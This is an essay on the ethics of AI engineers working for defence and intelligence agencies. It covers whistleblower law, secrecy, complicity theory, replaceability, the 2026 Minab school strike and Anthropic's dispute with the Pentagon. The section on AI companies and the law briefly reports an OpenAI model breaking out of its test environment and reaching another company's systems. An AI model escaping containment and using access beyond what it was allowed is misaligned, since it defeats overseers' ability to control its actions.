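A complaint can take much longer than three weeks to reach Congress. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) published a letter about one filed in May 2025, which eight congressional leaders first saw, heavily redacted, the following February. The complaint concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. Her office refused to give the leaders the intelligence report behind it, citing executive privilege, a president's claimed right to keep some information from Congress. Klepper (2026), in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*, reported that her office denied holding the complaint up and that the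 watchdog had not found it credible. The case therefore doesn't show that anyone hid real wrongdoing. But the law required Gabbard herself to give the whistleblower instructions for reaching Congress safely, and according to the letter, she still hadn't done so.

Since 2014, federal law has barred agencies from firing intelligence employees or revoking their clearances for reporting wrongdoing through official channels. Contractors gained specific protection from reprisals in 2018. But an employee who loses her clearance can't sue under the 2014 law, and an agency's head may reject a watchdog's recommendation to remedy a reprisal. *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, a fact sheet from POGO, a group that monitors the government, calls the protections "toothless" without independent enforcement.

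The rules also exclude disagreements about policy, which matters a great deal to people who take these jobs because they fear advanced AI. A tester can report officials who hide a failed safety test from Congress. But if she thinks a model that passed its tests will worsen an arms race with China, the law treats that as a policy disagreement.

The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community counted 318 complaints and seven "urgent concern" submissions in six months, according to its *Semiannual Report* (2026). The office has a legal right to see records across the intelligence agencies but can't reach most of them on its own computers, so it often has to request them from units whose leaders may be under investigation. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that President Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general across the government by June. Curlee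 (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that intelligence staff are learning from firings and lost clearances to keep quiet.

An executive order of November 2026 requires government contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks them for information and to follow its instructions on what to withhold. Will (2026) reports in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* that contractors that don't comply may lose their contracts. A procurement scholar told Will that the order was "clearly unconstitutional". If the order stands, an AI company that discovered a misuse of its model might need White House approval to answer a congressional committee's questions about it.

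### AI companies and the law in late 2026

Most American whistleblower laws for private employees protect people who report particular kinds of lawbreaking, but many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

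The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if no crime is involved. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding similar protections to the annual defence bill and extending them to contractors. Neither measure had become law by August. California's SB 53 already protects some AI employees, but it sets a very high threshold for the dangers they report, at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

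Congress has also considered broader bills. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced one to protect whistleblowers at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026), the House debated another bill on 30 November but postponed the vote. That bill would protect federal contractors who report wrongdoing from reprisals, including those ordered by government officials.

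### Publishing and leaking

The duty of secrecy continues after a worker leaves a secret job. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) quotes the agency's policy, which imposes a "lifetime obligation" to protect NSA information and to submit for review anything intended for publication. A tester who moved to a university might have to send the government her papers on AI security for the rest of her career. Publishing without permission can be expensive even if nothing in the text is secret. In 1980, the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a former CIA officer's book about Vietnam, although the government didn't claim that the book contained classified information.

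The law requires secrecy agreements to state that they don't override the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. The two standard government forms do so, but the NSA's own security agreement lacked the current wording, as did the template for the briefing sheets that people acknowledge when they enter a compartment. The agency couldn't produce a list of its agreements. It promised to correct the forms, and it trains employees every year on how to report wrongdoing. Government Executive (2026) reported that the administration has proposed a standard secrecy agreement for federal employees generally, and that the proposal has drawn criticism from both parties.

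Someone who gives secret defence information to a newspaper can go to prison for up to ten years for each offence under the Espionage Act of 1917. American courts don't let defendants argue that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, got more than five years for leaking one report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems.

Canada offers a narrow defence to officials permanently bound to secrecy by law. They can avoid conviction if they revealed a crime someone committed while working for the government and the public interest in revealing it outweighed the interest in secrecy. Normally, they must first have told a senior official, then an independent review body, and had no response within a reasonable time. They may skip these steps if they need to speak out to prevent death or serious injury. The Canadian rule is fairer than the American one because a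 court can consider why the person spoke, but it wouldn't protect someone who exposed an AI project that was dangerous but legal.

### Edward Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked at the NSA for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, gave journalists a huge collection of secret documents. One was a court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over daily records of whom its customers called, when, and for how long. Three months before the order became public, the Director of National Intelligence had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. A federal privacy board later found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In 2015, an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it.

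Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013.

| Issue | For Snowden | Against Snowden |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful channels | Contractors had no specific protection from reprisals, and the programme's overseers had already approved it. | Contractors had been able to take complaints to Congress through an inspector general since 1998. |
| Benefits | The public learned of an unlawful programme, and Congress ended it. | Most of the documents had nothing to do with that programme. |
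| Harm | The government has never publicly shown that anyone died as a result. | Foreign targets learned how the NSA spied on them, and much of the damage may be secret. |
| Authority | Voters couldn't judge a programme that officials had denied. | One contractor overruled elected officials and judges. |
| Punishment | A court wouldn't have let him argue that he served the public. | He fled instead of facing trial. |

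A lawful complaint from Snowden would probably not have stopped the collection of phone records. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, already knew about it. He had warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government secretly interpreted the law, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining what he meant.

This is a much stronger justification for revealing the phone records order than for handing over the other documents. Some of those exposed mass surveillance of foreigners, who had at least as much reason to know about it and even fewer ways to object. But others described spying on foreign governments and armed forces, which is a normal task for an intelligence agency.

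In 1992, the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that his country was still developing new nerve agents while it negotiated a treaty to ban chemical weapons. Russia prosecuted him and later dropped the case. Anyone who thinks employees should never leak has to condemn him too. An American who admires Mirzayanov but condemns every American leaker needs a reason for treating them differently other than whose secrets they leaked.

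Leaking is easiest to defend if it exposes a serious wrong that lawful complaints have failed to stop, or clearly would fail to stop, and if it reveals no more than the public needs to know. For example, a tester could reveal that her agency had ignored a failed safety test without publishing the attack that made the model fail, though she would still risk prison.

### Whether citizens can consent to secrets

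Some legitimate operations only work in secret. Germany would have changed its ciphers if it had known Bletchley Park was reading them, and a public list of unrepaired flaws in water systems would help criminals attack those systems. But a democratic government is supposed to act with its citizens' consent, and they can't approve of a programme or vote against it if they don't know it exists.

Citizens can consent through the representatives who see the secrets for them, as is often argued, but only if officials tell those representatives the truth and the representatives can act on what they learn. The Senate heard a false answer about the phone records, and Wyden couldn't explain the true one to voters.

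The political theorist Dennis Thompson suggested a better answer: the public can openly debate what kinds of things its government may keep secret. Citizens know that police with a warrant may tap a suspect's phone, for example, and can accept or reject that rule without knowing whose phones are tapped. The phone records programme fails this test because the government's interpretation of the law was secret. The White House's unpublished framework for testing AI models is hard to defend for the same reason. A public version could set out who runs the tests, which dangers they look for and who gets the results, without explaining how to attack anything.

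Even when the rules for American surveillance are public, foreigners haven't agreed to it just because Americans voted for it. A woman in Lagos who knows the rules can at least protect her messages. An engineer in Beijing can't justify secret work by voters' consent, because Chinese citizens can't vote the government out. He would have to justify it by what it does, such as protecting hospitals from attack.

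### What an applicant can find out first

Before she accepts the job, the engineer can't learn which operations her results will support, but she can find out how much she would be allowed to know. She can ask which offices routinely receive test reports, whether testers ever hear how others used the reports, and whether staff can turn down a project without losing their jobs.

She should also check who her legal employer would be. At the federal testing centre, she would work for the Commerce Department, where the general federal whistleblower law would cover at least her unclassified work. That law excludes NSA employees, who depend on the whistleblower rules for intelligence agencies instead. She can look up whether her agency's inspector general is permanent or temporary and read the office's public reports. At an AI company, she can ask whether anyone there can check how the government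 uses its models, and what the company would do if it discovered a breach.

Before signing, she should ask for blank copies of every secrecy agreement and show them to a lawyer who knows this field. She should find out which of her future papers the government would have to review and how long reviews usually take. Former employees can't discuss classified projects, but they can often tell her whether people who raised objections kept their jobs.

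## How far contributors share responsibility for harm

The tester may do her job carefully and still learn, years later, that an army relied on her report before it bombed a block of flats. Thousands of people will have had some part in the bombing, including those who trained the model, bought the software, fuelled the aircraft or approved the target. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of "many hands" in 1980. He argued that so many officials contribute to what a government does, and in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

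Thompson would judge each official separately, by what she contributed and by whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that is unfair to a minister who couldn't have known about the decision. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats a clerk who objected the same as a clerk who forged the file.

Adding more contributors to a harm also doesn't reduce each one's responsibility proportionally. *Enhancement and desert*, a philosophy paper, compares three people who rob a shop together with a fourth who robs another shop alone. Few people would punish each of the three only a third as severely as the fourth. Many American states go further and hold everyone who takes part in a felony responsible for a death it causes, according to *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*. So the tester can't divide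 the deaths by the number of contributors and conclude that she is responsible for only a small fraction of one. She may still be much less to blame than the officer who approved the target, but that depends on what each of them did and knew.

### Taking part or making a difference

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for a harm without making any difference to it. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed about 25,000 people. So many aircraft took part that the firestorm would have been much the same without any one crew. If airmen were accountable only for the difference each of them made, none would be accountable for the bombing. Kutz therefore holds people accountable for what they do together if each of them intends to do his part, however little difference that part makes.

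Under Kutz's principle, an engineer who joins a targeting project shares responsibility for its wrongs even if her colleagues never use her code. But someone who trains a general model to help students and office workers doesn't intend to take part in a war, so the principle may not apply to her even if an army depends on her model. In *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, Lawson (2013) extends the principle to anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm, whether or not they contribute causally.

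Critics of these views can object that the engineer whose code went unused may have been reckless but didn't hurt anybody. *Being implicated* tests this objection with a case in which a large group of people pour enough paint solvent into a lake to kill the fish many times over, because a reliable source has told them it is harmless. Adam knows that it is toxic and adds a little of his own, which makes no difference. The paper argues that people may resent Adam's recklessness but not hold the dead fish against him. They could do so if everyone else had also acted culpably. An engineer who alone knew what a tool was for would rarely be in Adam's position, though, because she could have told her colleagues.

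Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin take a position in between. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book, they define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that is at least potentially causal. A back-up assassin who never fires is complicit, because his shot would have been needed if the first assassin had missed. Most of the Dresden crews would be complicit too, since each would have mattered if enough others had turned back. This is the most useful of these views for someone choosing a job, because she can't know in advance which of her contributions will matter, but she can often see which ones might.

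### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Their book, *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), makes blame for complicity a function of four things: how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for her own act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to the book, gives the formula in symbols:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

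| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CB | How blameworthy the contributor is for her complicity |
| BF, badness factor | How bad the main wrong is, regardless of how wicked the person who commits it is |
| RF, responsibility factor | Whether she acts voluntarily, and whether she knows, or could and should know, both that she is contributing and that the act she contributes to is wrong |
| CF, contribution factor | How central her contribution is, how close it comes to the harm, whether she can reverse it, when she makes it, whether she helps to plan the wrong, and how far she adapts to the wrongdoer's plan |
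| SP, shared purpose | How far her aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly she holds them, and how much they guide what she does |

The first half of the formula measures blame for contributing, and the second adds blame for wanting the wrong to happen. Someone who shares none of the wrongdoer's aims can therefore still be to blame. If she acts under complete compulsion, or couldn't have known what she was contributing to, RF is zero and so is her blame. Need-to-know rules may excuse a worker in this way, but only for what she couldn't have found out.

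The book uses a case of coercion to distinguish how bad an act is from how much someone is to blame for it. Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress.

The formula covers only people who help with someone else's wrong. People who plan or carry out a wrong together are "co-principals", and each bears full responsibility. The online guide classes a researcher who improves a face recognition algorithm as a contributor to later abuses, but classes consultants as co-principals if they install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. An engineer who works alongside an army's planners and adapts a tool to their plan may also be a co-principal.

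This judgement is also only provisional. In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) apply the account to doctors at fertility clinics that push unproven extra treatments. They explain that complicity always counts against a person, but other considerations may show that she isn't to blame overall.

### Three people behind one air strike

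Suppose an army bombs a block of flats to kill one junior officer, knowing that dozens of residents will die. The attack is plainly disproportionate, so give it a badness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three engineers contributed:

- The tester measured how reliably a language model summarises surveillance reports. She knew that the army might use it to choose targets, but she never saw the targeting tool.
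- The builder turned the model into a tool that recommends buildings to strike, and knew how the army chose among them.
- The trainer helped to create the model for the general public. She had read that armies used such models.

None of them wanted the residents to die, so SP is 0 for all three. The other scores are illustrative, with a plausible range in brackets.

| Engineer | RF | CF | Blame | Lowest to highest |
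|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 0.5 (0.4–0.6) | 0.3 (0.2–0.4) | 0.12 | 0.06–0.19 |
| Builder | 0.9 (0.8–1.0) | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) | 0.50 | 0.32–0.72 |
| Trainer | 0.3 (0.1–0.5) | 0.4 (0.2–0.6) | 0.10 | 0.02–0.24 |

The builder's blame, for example, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. She ranks first throughout these ranges, because even her lowest result is above the others' highest. She would rank first even if we didn't multiply the scores, under any rule by which more responsibility or more contribution means more blame, because she scores higher than the other two on both. Making the attack more or less bad wouldn't change the order, since it affects all three equally.

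The order of the tester and the trainer is much less secure. If the trainer's responsibility rises from 0.3 to 0.4, perhaps because a colleague has told her about the army's contract, her blame rises to 0.13, more than the tester's. The builder's lead also depends on her circumstances. If she works in a state that would imprison her for refusing, her responsibility might fall to 0.2 and her blame to 0.11, slightly below the tester's. A threat to sack her would excuse her much less. If the tester hides a finding that the model often mistakes schools for barracks, her responsibility might be 1 and her contribution 0.7, making her blame 0.56, more than the builder's.

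A deeper problem with multiplying these scores is that nobody has a unit for voluntariness or centrality. Suppose a second philosopher squares every contribution score. The three engineers still rank in the same order on contribution, but the tester's blame is now 0.036 and the trainer's is 0.038, so they swap places in the blame ranking even though only the numbering of the scale has changed. Claims such as "the builder is four times as blameworthy as the tester" therefore mean very little.

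The second half of the formula is odd too, because it leaves out badness. If the trainer had half-shared the army's purpose (an SP of 0.5), her blame would rise by 0.15, the same amount as if she had half-shared a bicycle thief's purpose. Whoever sets the SP score could allow for this, but the formula doesn't require it. Hugo Slim, a scholar of humanitarian ethics, calls the framework "a bit clunky" in a review of *On Complicity and Compromise*, though he thinks it will help people reason about their predicament. The book's looser claim, that blame depends on all four factors, is much safer than the arithmetic. That claim is enough to show that the builder has the most to justify, and that the tester and the trainer would each need to look harder at what they knew.

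### Developers of civilian AI

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that a developer who never set out to help an army may still be responsible for helping it, because developers answer for any use they could reasonably have foreseen. They imagine a machine that kills a stranger whenever a certain person takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. That person isn't to blame for the death if he has never heard of the machine. But someone who throws a rock at another person's head is still to blame if he refuses to think about where it will land.

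Military use of civilian AI is easy to foresee. Palantir, a defence software company, demonstrated a battlefield assistant that ran on an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that anyone had designed that model for conflict. They argue that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can improve almost every other one, from missile design to intelligence processing. This is their reply to the objection that hammers can also kill, yet nobody blames the people who make them.

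That reply shows that the stakes are high, but it doesn't show that the trainer could have foreseen any particular wrong. She can be nearly certain that some army will use her model and still have no idea which army, or whether it will use the model to plan a massacre or to schedule lorry repairs. Her responsibility is therefore mostly for taking precautions against likely kinds of misuse. Trusilo and Danks suggest three:

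- testing the model's uses in conflict with people who have different kinds of expertise
- putting a digital watermark in its weights
- monitoring and reporting its use in conflicts.

They think that a developer who takes such steps may reduce her responsibility or even remove it.

These precautions suit a company whose model reaches an army by accident. A watermark could help investigators identify the model after a strike, but it wouldn't prevent one. Monitoring is of little use on a classified network, where Anthropic, for instance, couldn't see the military's prompts. Once a company has signed a contract with the armed forces, its engineers know about the military use and no longer have to foresee it. They should then ask what the contract allows and who checks it, which someone who released a free model years earlier never had the chance to do.

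### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. A local prosecutor put the total at 156, after earlier Iranian reports of 168 or more.

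The evidence that American forces carried out the attack is very strong. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry found that officers at US Central Command, which was running the war, had set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but a fence had separated the two by 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. As of June, the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base, and by late October it still hadn't published its inquiry.

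The attack on the Minab school is a clear example of the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to one harm. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, before the attack, in a note that nobody saw, partly because the military's computer systems didn't share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes a CNN investigation that found the military had ignored warnings about old target data. KEYT reported that an official told CNN the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

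In the wider campaign, the military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and proposed ways to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Anthropic's AI model Claude worked inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, The Decoder reports.

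Sources disagree about whether AI helped put the school on the list. Officials told The New York Times that Claude identified points of interest but didn't directly create targets, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the operation also blamed people instead of AI. But Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, and that officials saw too much reliance on AI as one of several causes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

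These accounts may all be true. Maven could have recommended the building because a database still listed it as a naval facility, and an officer could then have approved it without checking. Nobody has shown publicly whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The old record could have misled a slower process too, or an extra day might have given someone time to look at a recent photograph.

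The public evidence therefore supports some judgements about blame better than others. If the reports are right, officers who ignored warnings about old data could and should have known the risk, and their decisions led almost directly to the harm. Leaders who rushed the preparation of targets share the blame. A United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime because American forces had recklessly ignored a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note had tried to correct the mistake.

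How much blame Maven's builders deserve depends on facts that the government hasn't released. They deserve a great deal if they knew that the software presented old records as current and delivered it anyway, but much less if the screen showed the age of the data and officers ignored it. Even if Petraeus is right that a human decided, that wouldn't clear the builders in either case, because one person's blame doesn't reduce another's. A recommendation from Maven wouldn't excuse the officer who accepted it either.

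Theories of complicity have different implications for the people who trained Claude. Nothing public shows that Claude had any role in selecting this building, so on a causal view nobody can yet say that its trainers contributed to these deaths. On Kutz's view, engineers who deliberately fitted Claude into the targeting system took part in the campaign, and they might share responsibility for its wrongs even if the model never processed the school's file. Someone who worked only on the public version of Claude is less closely connected to the harm on either view.

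The evidence about Maven is better for some American strikes in Iraq in 2024. A senior technology official at Central Command said publicly that Maven had helped to identify the targets, and the military later admitted that one civilian had died. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But the official was describing the strikes as a group, and did not explain how the military chose the one that killed him.

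Engineers could also have helped prevent the deaths in Minab. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A program that compared each target with recent satellite images might have detected the sports field. But its builder would have had to make sure officers had time to act on its warnings, because the military reportedly ignored warnings in February.

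### Is every taxpayer complicit?

An American who pays income tax helped buy the missiles that hit the school. She knows, or should know, that her government sometimes uses her money to do wrong. So by Lepora and Goodin's standard she seems complicit too, and if everyone is complicit, the engineer's complicity hardly matters.

Lepora and Goodin can accept that the taxpayer is complicit. As Slim explains, they set the threshold low on purpose, because someone who crosses it merely "has a case to answer". They also don't think complicity is always wrong. Oskar Schindler contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust, and this was the best thing he could have done.

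The taxpayer bears very little blame. The government will punish her if she refuses to pay, and it can usually take the money anyway. Her taxes also fund hospitals and pensions, and she plans nothing and adapts nothing to the army's needs. If her responsibility is 0.1 and her contribution is one hundred-millionth, her blame for the attack on the flats is at most one-billionth, compared with 0.50 for the builder. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but she ranks below the builder whatever the exact values because she scores lower on both factors.

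Responsibility for harm depends on how freely and knowingly someone contributes and how specific the contribution is, and a job title is only a rough guide to that. A cook at an intelligence agency, for example, chose to work there, but her work is the same whether the analysts are tracking a kidnapper or a dissident. Her contribution is closer to a taxpayer's than to that of someone who builds a targeting tool. An investor outside government who puts money into a company because it sells weapons to a brutal regime bears more responsibility than she does.

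A person with a case to answer should also do something about it. Stanbury and colleagues say that a complicit doctor owes a meaningful response, such as challenging the practice, reducing her own part in it, or openly explaining her role while raising her concerns. For a taxpayer, voting and complaining may be enough. The tester can do more, because officers rely on her judgement. She can write in her report that she tested how well the model summarises documents but not how well it chooses buildings, so that nobody can cite her signature as approval of both.

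## Whether refusing changes anything if someone else will do the work

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, and his wife has to work to support their small children, which strains the family. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that the job would otherwise go to a man with no scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

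If only results matter, George should accept the job. His family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. George has built his life partly around convictions like this one. If he has to drop it whenever someone else's plans mean that doing so would bring better results, other people's projects determine how he lives. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and his deepest commitments.

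The obvious objection is that George's integrity doesn't help anyone the weapons kill. If his refusal brings a new nerve agent into use a year earlier, the victims suffer for it. But Williams didn't think integrity should always come first. In a companion story, a traveller can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and if he refuses, soldiers will kill all twenty. Williams thought he probably should shoot. The traveller can see the people he would save, whereas George has only an older colleague's guess about how fast two chemists would work.

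### Small shares and willing substitutes

In 1975 Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined the excuse "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". People use it to make two separate claims.

One argument against refusing is that a single person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one bowl of beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that even a tiny contribution to a harm must count as part of it.

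The other claim is that someone else would do the work anyway, which is what the older chemist tells George. Glover thought this could be a good argument. He had little sympathy for people who refuse only to keep their own hands clean while the harm goes ahead. But he warned that people accept the excuse too easily because they forget the side effects of what they do. A scientist who turns down weapons work, for example, may encourage others to do the same.

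William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, used replaceability to defend taking morally controversial jobs. He argued that if a bank will fill a post anyway, an altruist may as well take it and give away much of her salary, which the next candidate probably wouldn't do. In an evil job, she could try to do the work less well than her replacement would. MacAskill didn't extend this defence to careers he called reprehensible, such as contract killing. He thought someone with a conscience was unlikely to manage to do such a job, and that it would ruin her ability to persuade others to give.

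The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a blog post on MacAskill's view, objects that these reasons don't distinguish bankers from gangsters. Many people who thought they were good have done terrible things, and the drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses and schools. The post argues that without some independent limit, replaceability can justify any job that a worse candidate would otherwise take.

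In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that replaceability can't excuse acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights, but can count when a job does harm only indirectly. The post's author replied with the case of ten hitmen who each give their victim a dose of poison too small to kill him on its own. The case is like that of Glover's bandits, and the harm is still direct even though the hitmen divide the murder among themselves.

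Chappell's limit is the most useful part of this exchange. It rules out torturing a prisoner, even if the next interrogator would be harsher. The tester may still consider who would replace her, since officials may use her results in many ways. Someone who builds a targeting tool for an unjust war is much closer to the hitmen's position. MacAskill's advice about working badly is useless to the tester, because careless tests would leave hospitals exposed.

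### Calculating the difference one person makes

The effect of accepting a job is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what happens if she doesn't. Suppose an army fighting an unjust war offers an engineer two years' work on a targeting tool. If a skilled engineer did the work without adding safeguards, it would cause ten extra civilian deaths a month, or 240 in total. The engineer who was offered the job would add checks that prevent 30% of those deaths, so there would be 168 extra deaths if she accepted.

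If she refuses, the expected number of deaths depends on four things:

- **p**, the chance that the army finds a replacement, which is 0.9
- **d**, the delay before he starts, which is four months
- **k**, his skill compared with hers, which is 0.9
- **s**, the share of deaths that his scruples lead him to prevent, which is 0.

The expected number is p × 10(24 − d) × k × (1 − s), or 0.9 × 200 × 0.9 × 1, which is 162. Accepting would therefore lead to six more deaths than refusing, even though the replacement has no scruples. In each later row of the table, one assumption differs from the starting case.

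| Assumption | Deaths if she accepts | Deaths if she refuses | Effect of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 168 | 162 | 6 more deaths |
| The army is certain to replace her | 168 | 180 | 12 fewer |
| The delay is two months | 168 | 178 | 10 fewer |
| The replacement is as skilled as she is | 168 | 180 | 12 fewer |
| The replacement prevents 10% of deaths | 168 | 146 | 22 more |
| Her managers let her prevent only 10% | 216 | 162 | 54 more |

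If the other values in the first row stay the same, accepting saves lives when the chance of replacement is above about 93%, the delay is below about three and a quarter months, or her checks prevent more than 32.5% of deaths. Nobody could estimate these values accurately enough to be sure whether accepting would save lives. The estimate for her checks is probably the least reliable, because a manager can switch them off. Her skill could also reduce deaths, since a clumsy engineer's tool might hit the wrong buildings.

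An applicant should also ask who told her about the replacement. Recruiters want to fill the post, so they have a reason to say that the next candidate is worse.

A full comparison includes what the engineer and her rival would each do if they didn't take the job. If she could save 20 lives in another job, that outweighs the 12 she would save by accepting in the second row. If she accepts, the zealous rival might join another weapons project. Her refusal might also influence other people, as Glover pointed out. In the second row, refusing is the better choice if there is more than a one in fifteen chance that it would lead colleagues to refuse too and so end the project.

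Being replaceable reduces the good a person does as well as the harm. Suppose the tester's work would prevent 50 deaths from attacks on hospitals over two years. If a replacement is as likely, slow and skilled as in the starting case, about 34 of them would be prevented without her, so she adds only about 16. People who excuse a harmful job by saying that someone else would do it should also lower their estimate of the good a useful job does.

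Career advisers can easily contradict themselves by telling a candidate both that qualified people are desperately scarce and that an agency would replace her at once if she refused. Both claims can be true only if the scarce quality is concern about AI's dangers and the agency is willing to hire someone without it.

### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic got a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it signed a two-year agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department didn't treat Anthropic's usage restrictions as a security risk at the time.

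In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military AI platform, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic agreed to drop all except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

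Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that covers only Americans. He didn't oppose autonomous weapons in principle and thought they "may prove critical" to national defence, but said current models weren't reliable enough to run them. He offered to help improve the models, but the department didn't accept.

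Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second implied it was essential. On 26 February he announced that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, and promised a smooth handover if the department chose another supplier.

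The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. The company accepted use for all lawful purposes, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also reflected human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. In a memo to his staff, which the news site The Information published, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's promised "safety layer" as "safety theater".

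Talks with Anthropic nevertheless continued. Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, wrote to Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here". The company received formal notice of its designation the same day. The two sides never reached a deal. In May the department made agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks.

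### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge suspended the designation | 8 April: the court refused to suspend it |
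| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining objection was a lack of "trust", which officials linked to the company's statements in the press. Government lawyers admitted that no law let Hegseth ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin left Hegseth's department free to choose another supplier.

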